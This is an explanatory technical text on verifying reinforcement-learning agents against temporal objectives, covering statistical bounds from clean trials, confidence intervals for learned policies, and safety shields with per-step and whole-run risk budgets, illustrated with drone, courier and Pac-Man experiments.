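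Whether a run satisfies a Rabin or Streett objective cannot be determined from a finite log alone, because a run's finite beginning never affects whether it succeeds. A log of a thousand patrol laps could come from a run that continues forever or from one that ends on the next lap. The outcome can sometimes be determined if the operator also knows the map. For example, if the operator knows that no action leads out of the river, a log that ends there shows that the task has failed.

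### Clean trials

Repeated trials provide statistical evidence. Suppose n independent trials each fail with the same unknown probability f. They all succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If this is below 0.05 for some value of f, a clean record would be surprising under that value, and the operator can rule it out with 95% confidence. The largest value that remains is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 1%, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%. The bound is positive for every n, so no number of clean trials establishes probability one.

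The 95% means that a policy whose true failure rate is above the bound passes such a test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a particular policy meets the bound. The calculation also assumes that the policy and the conditions stay the same, so three hundred flights in calm weather provide little evidence about flights in a storm.

### From a trial to an endless run

The bound applies to whatever the operator counts as a trial. If a trial is one lap, 300 clean laps are consistent with a 1% risk of failure per lap. At that risk, the probability that the next 300 laps all succeed is 0.05. The probability that the patrol continues forever without a failure is zero, as it is for any fixed risk above zero.

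The operator must know something about the model to draw a conclusion about the endless run. Suppose the operator knows that the two posts form a loop that the courier can never leave. A courier who reaches post 1 will then patrol forever, so each trial can be a single journey from the depot. After 59 journeys without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the policy satisfies the whole objective with probability at least 0.95.

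A lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, like the one that makes PAC guarantees possible, can also provide the link. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use such a bound in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) when they don't know which transitions exist. If the operator knows that any leak in the loop would have probability at least 0.01 per lap, 299 clean laps give 95% confidence that there is no leak, and therefore that a courier in the loop patrols forever with probability one. But the laps rule out only leaks of 0.01 or more, so the operator has to rely on the assumption to exclude smaller ones.

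### Certificates for learned policies

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, use test runs to certify policies that several agents have learned together. After training, they fix the policies and run n new episodes. They need new ones because a policy may do well in its training episodes partly by luck. If a share p̂ of the new episodes succeeds, the true success probability lies in the interval

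p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with confidence at least 1 − δ. The test certifies a threshold if the whole interval is at or above it, and rejects the threshold if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the interval extends 0.043 to either side of the observed success rate. If every episode succeeds, its lower end is therefore only 0.957, whereas the 3/n rule gives a lower bound of 0.997. The interval is simple to compute but wide when nearly every episode succeeds. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use in their work on shields, would have a lower end of 0.996 if every episode succeeded.

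Adalat and colleagues tested eight games, with five training runs for each and 1,000 new episodes per run. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, one agent's objective had a threshold of 0.9. Every episode succeeded, so the test certified the threshold. In a harvesting game, an agent had to collect an apple without ever being hit, with probability at least 0.8. Its average success rate was 0.817, with an interval from 0.774 to 0.860, so the result was inconclusive. At the same success rate, certifying the threshold would take about 6,400 episodes.

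The same episodes can test several objectives if the allowed error δ is divided among them. With ten objectives and 1,000 episodes, each interval widens from 0.043 to 0.055 on either side, and all ten are then correct together with 95% confidence. The intervals bound each objective's probability separately, not the probability that all ten hold on the same run.

All these objectives concern finite episodes. For a Rabin or Streett objective, the operator would still need to know something about the model, such as that the system cannot leave a certain loop.

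### Shields that exclude every risk

A shield is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks the action if it is too dangerous, whereas testing reveals failures only after they happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields that work during and after learning. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

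An algorithm computes such a shield by treating the unsafe states like the set B of a Rabin pair. It deletes them, along with every action that might lead to a deleted state and every state left without an action. The shield blocks the deleted actions. In a finite MDP, the same method works for both sure and almost-sure safety, because any run that reaches an unsafe state does so after a finite sequence of steps that has positive probability. A policy that avoids unsafe states with probability one therefore avoids them on every run.

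Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield of this kind on a simulated delivery drone that shared a grid with a second drone. They computed the shield as if the second drone were trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never collided, even during training, and learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but had to learn from collisions.

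A shield for a Rabin or Streett objective can keep the agent among the states from which some policy succeeds with probability one. When both routes are open, it blocks the courier's bridge. The shield doesn't ensure success, because a courier allowed to wait at the depot could wait there forever. Könighofer and colleagues note that such a shield can be enough to reach a destination if the agent keeps trying random actions. The same reasoning works for objectives that only require visiting certain states infinitely often.

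Shielding alone fails when the run must also stop visiting certain states. In the MDP with states g and b, suppose the run must eventually stay in g forever. Success with probability one is possible from both states, so the shield blocks nothing. An agent that keeps trying random actions then almost surely returns to b infinitely often and fails. For such objectives, the shield must be combined with a policy that follows a good end component.

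### A risk allowed afresh at each step

If every action carries some risk, a shield that allows only risk-free actions will block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. For each action, they compute the lowest accident probability the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if δ times this probability is no higher than the safest action's. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

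The calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't enforce this. Könighofer and colleagues give an example of how risk accumulates when a shield allows a fixed amount of it at every step. An agent takes four steps, and its total probability of an accident must not exceed 0.1. At each step it chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could stay within the limit by choosing A from then on. It allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that always chooses B therefore has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Over 20 steps, the probability would be about 0.88.

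Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a high probability of an accident. They also note that over an infinite horizon this probability is often one whatever the agent does, so their shields look only ten steps ahead. They tested them on the game Pac-Man during 300 episodes of training:

| Maze size and number of ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
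|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% |

The shield did not always keep Pac-Man safe on the larger mazes, because its ten-step horizon was too short to detect some encirclements by the ghosts in time. It still raised the average score on the largest maze from −129 to 340.

In a second drone experiment, Könighofer and colleagues added wind that could push the drone into a building. Their shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer collisions during training. With a limit of 0, the drone flew all the way around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it stayed only slightly further from the buildings than the unshielded agent. These two agents learned faster and earned more reward than both the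 unshielded agent and the zero-limit agent.

### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent the accumulation by adding the remaining risk budget q to the state. The budget starts at the accident probability p that the designer permits for the whole run. When the agent takes action a in state s, it also assigns a new budget q(s′) to every possible next state s′, subject to

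Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

Each q(s′) must be at least the lowest accident probability achievable from s′, which is 1 if s′ is unsafe. If the agent randomises, the left side is an average over its actions.

The budget is never negative, its expected value never rises, and it equals one in an unsafe state. By the same argument as for a stochastic invariant, the run reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, no matter how long it lasts.

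In the example with four steps and p = 0.1, choosing B at the first step uses up the budget, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q(s′) exceeds 0.1 unless q(s′) is zero. The agent must then choose A for the remaining three steps. It could instead choose B with probability 0.5 at the first step, which would leave a budget of about 0.053 for the rest of the run.

A risk budget can't make a task achievable if the task requires taking the same risk forever. Suppose the courier has to cross the bridge on every lap, with a risk of 0.02 each time and a budget of 0.05. After two crossings, the remaining budget is about 0.011, which is too small to allow a third crossing with probability 1. If the courier can wait at a post, the shield eventually makes the courier wait there forever, which is safe but fails the patrol task.

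Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the 2025 shield on six tasks with limits from 0.001 to 0.05 and episodes of 40 to 1,000 steps. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout training. On the four grid tasks that involved avoiding bombs or lava, they also earned the highest possible reward or close to it. But they learned more slowly, especially on two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too close to the lava and they had to find a longer one. The unshielded agent learned the direct route at once.

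### Why a shield may block a safe policy

A shield that excludes all risk can allow every safe policy. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield enforcing a risk limit strictly between zero and one cannot, in general, allow every safe policy if it bases its decisions only on the history and the agent's current choice.

Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always causes an accident, and the probability of an accident must be at most 0.5. A policy that uses the dangerous exit in only one of the rooms meets this limit. A shield that allows both such policies has to allow the dangerous exit in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always has an accident. The shield can't distinguish these policies because it observes the agent's choice in only one room per run.

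With a whole-run budget, the agent has to declare its plan before the coin toss. It can assign a budget of one to either room and zero to the other, but not one to both. The proof by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that their shields allow every safe policy therefore doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues.

Heck and colleagues instead construct a shield from logged decisions. Their algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds the logged decisions one by one, keeping each only if every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful later one would need. The algorithm can also add new decisions between episodes. Updating the shield during an episode can allow unsafe policies, since each update might permit the choice the agent is about to make.

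The table shows some of the results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the accident probability, followed by the share of the agent's chosen actions that the shield allowed. The per-step shield limits the added risk of each action.

| Task | Limit | No shield | No risk allowed | Per-step shield | Shield from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% |
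| Drone delivery, small grid | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

On the power management task, the per-step shield blocked no actions, and the accident probability was almost 50 times the limit. On the large grid, it happened to stay within the limit while allowing more actions than the shield from logs. A per-step rule can therefore work well, but the designer has to check the overall risk separately. Heck and colleagues report the share of allowed actions rather than the reward, and allowing fewer actions doesn't necessarily reduce the reward.

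### Shields for unknown probabilities

Most shields require known transition probabilities, at least for the part of the system relevant to safety. The 2026 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimates an interval for each probability from samples and treats the result as a robust MDP. It then calculates the budget for the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield allows stays within the limit. The experiments set the confidence level of each interval high enough for this guarantee to hold with probability at least 0.95.

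The experiments covered two versions each of a streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact earned a high reward but often exceeded the permitted risk when there were few samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less. With more samples, the intervals shrank and the robust shields' reward came close to that of a shield with the true probabilities. On one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee staying within the limit.

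The test runs alone would be weak evidence for these shields. Each evaluation used 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, and even 45 episodes without a failure would only bound the failure rate at about 6%. Evidence for a 1% limit would have to come from the theorem and the sampled intervals.

### Choosing a requirement for a system in use

An almost-sure requirement covers the whole run and leaves no probability threshold to justify, but it may be impossible to meet. If wind can push a drone into a building from anywhere on the map, no shield can rule out every collision. Even a requirement that can be met can be very restrictive. In a small corridor with a pit, Heck and colleagues' risk-free shield allowed 2% of the actions that the reward-seeking agent chose. With a limit of 0.2, their shield built from logs allowed 97%, but the probability of an accident was 0.125, which may be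 too high if accidents are serious.

A threshold allows such exchanges, but it needs a defensible value and a stated period. As an example of a sensible requirement, Jansen and colleagues suggest limiting an autonomous taxi's probability of colliding with other cars to 0.5%, but they don't give a period. If the limit applies to each trip and the taxi makes 20 trips a day, it permits a collision every ten days on average. If it applies to the taxi's whole working life, it is far stricter. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of a mission, the life of a battery or the time a safety procedure needs as the period.

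Even when a task divides into clear periods, the risk accumulates from one period to the next. To keep a drone's risk over 1,000 missions below 1%, the designer must limit the risk per mission to about 0.00001. Showing this by testing alone would require about 300,000 missions without a failure, which is a strong reason to use a shield and a model when a reliable model is available.

The shield also has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't necessarily learn to avoid the dangers that a shield handles for it, so removing the shield can remove the guarantee. Even an almost-sure guarantee can be false if the model is wrong about which transitions have positive probability, so they also recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, for when the system enters a state that the shield was supposed to exclude.
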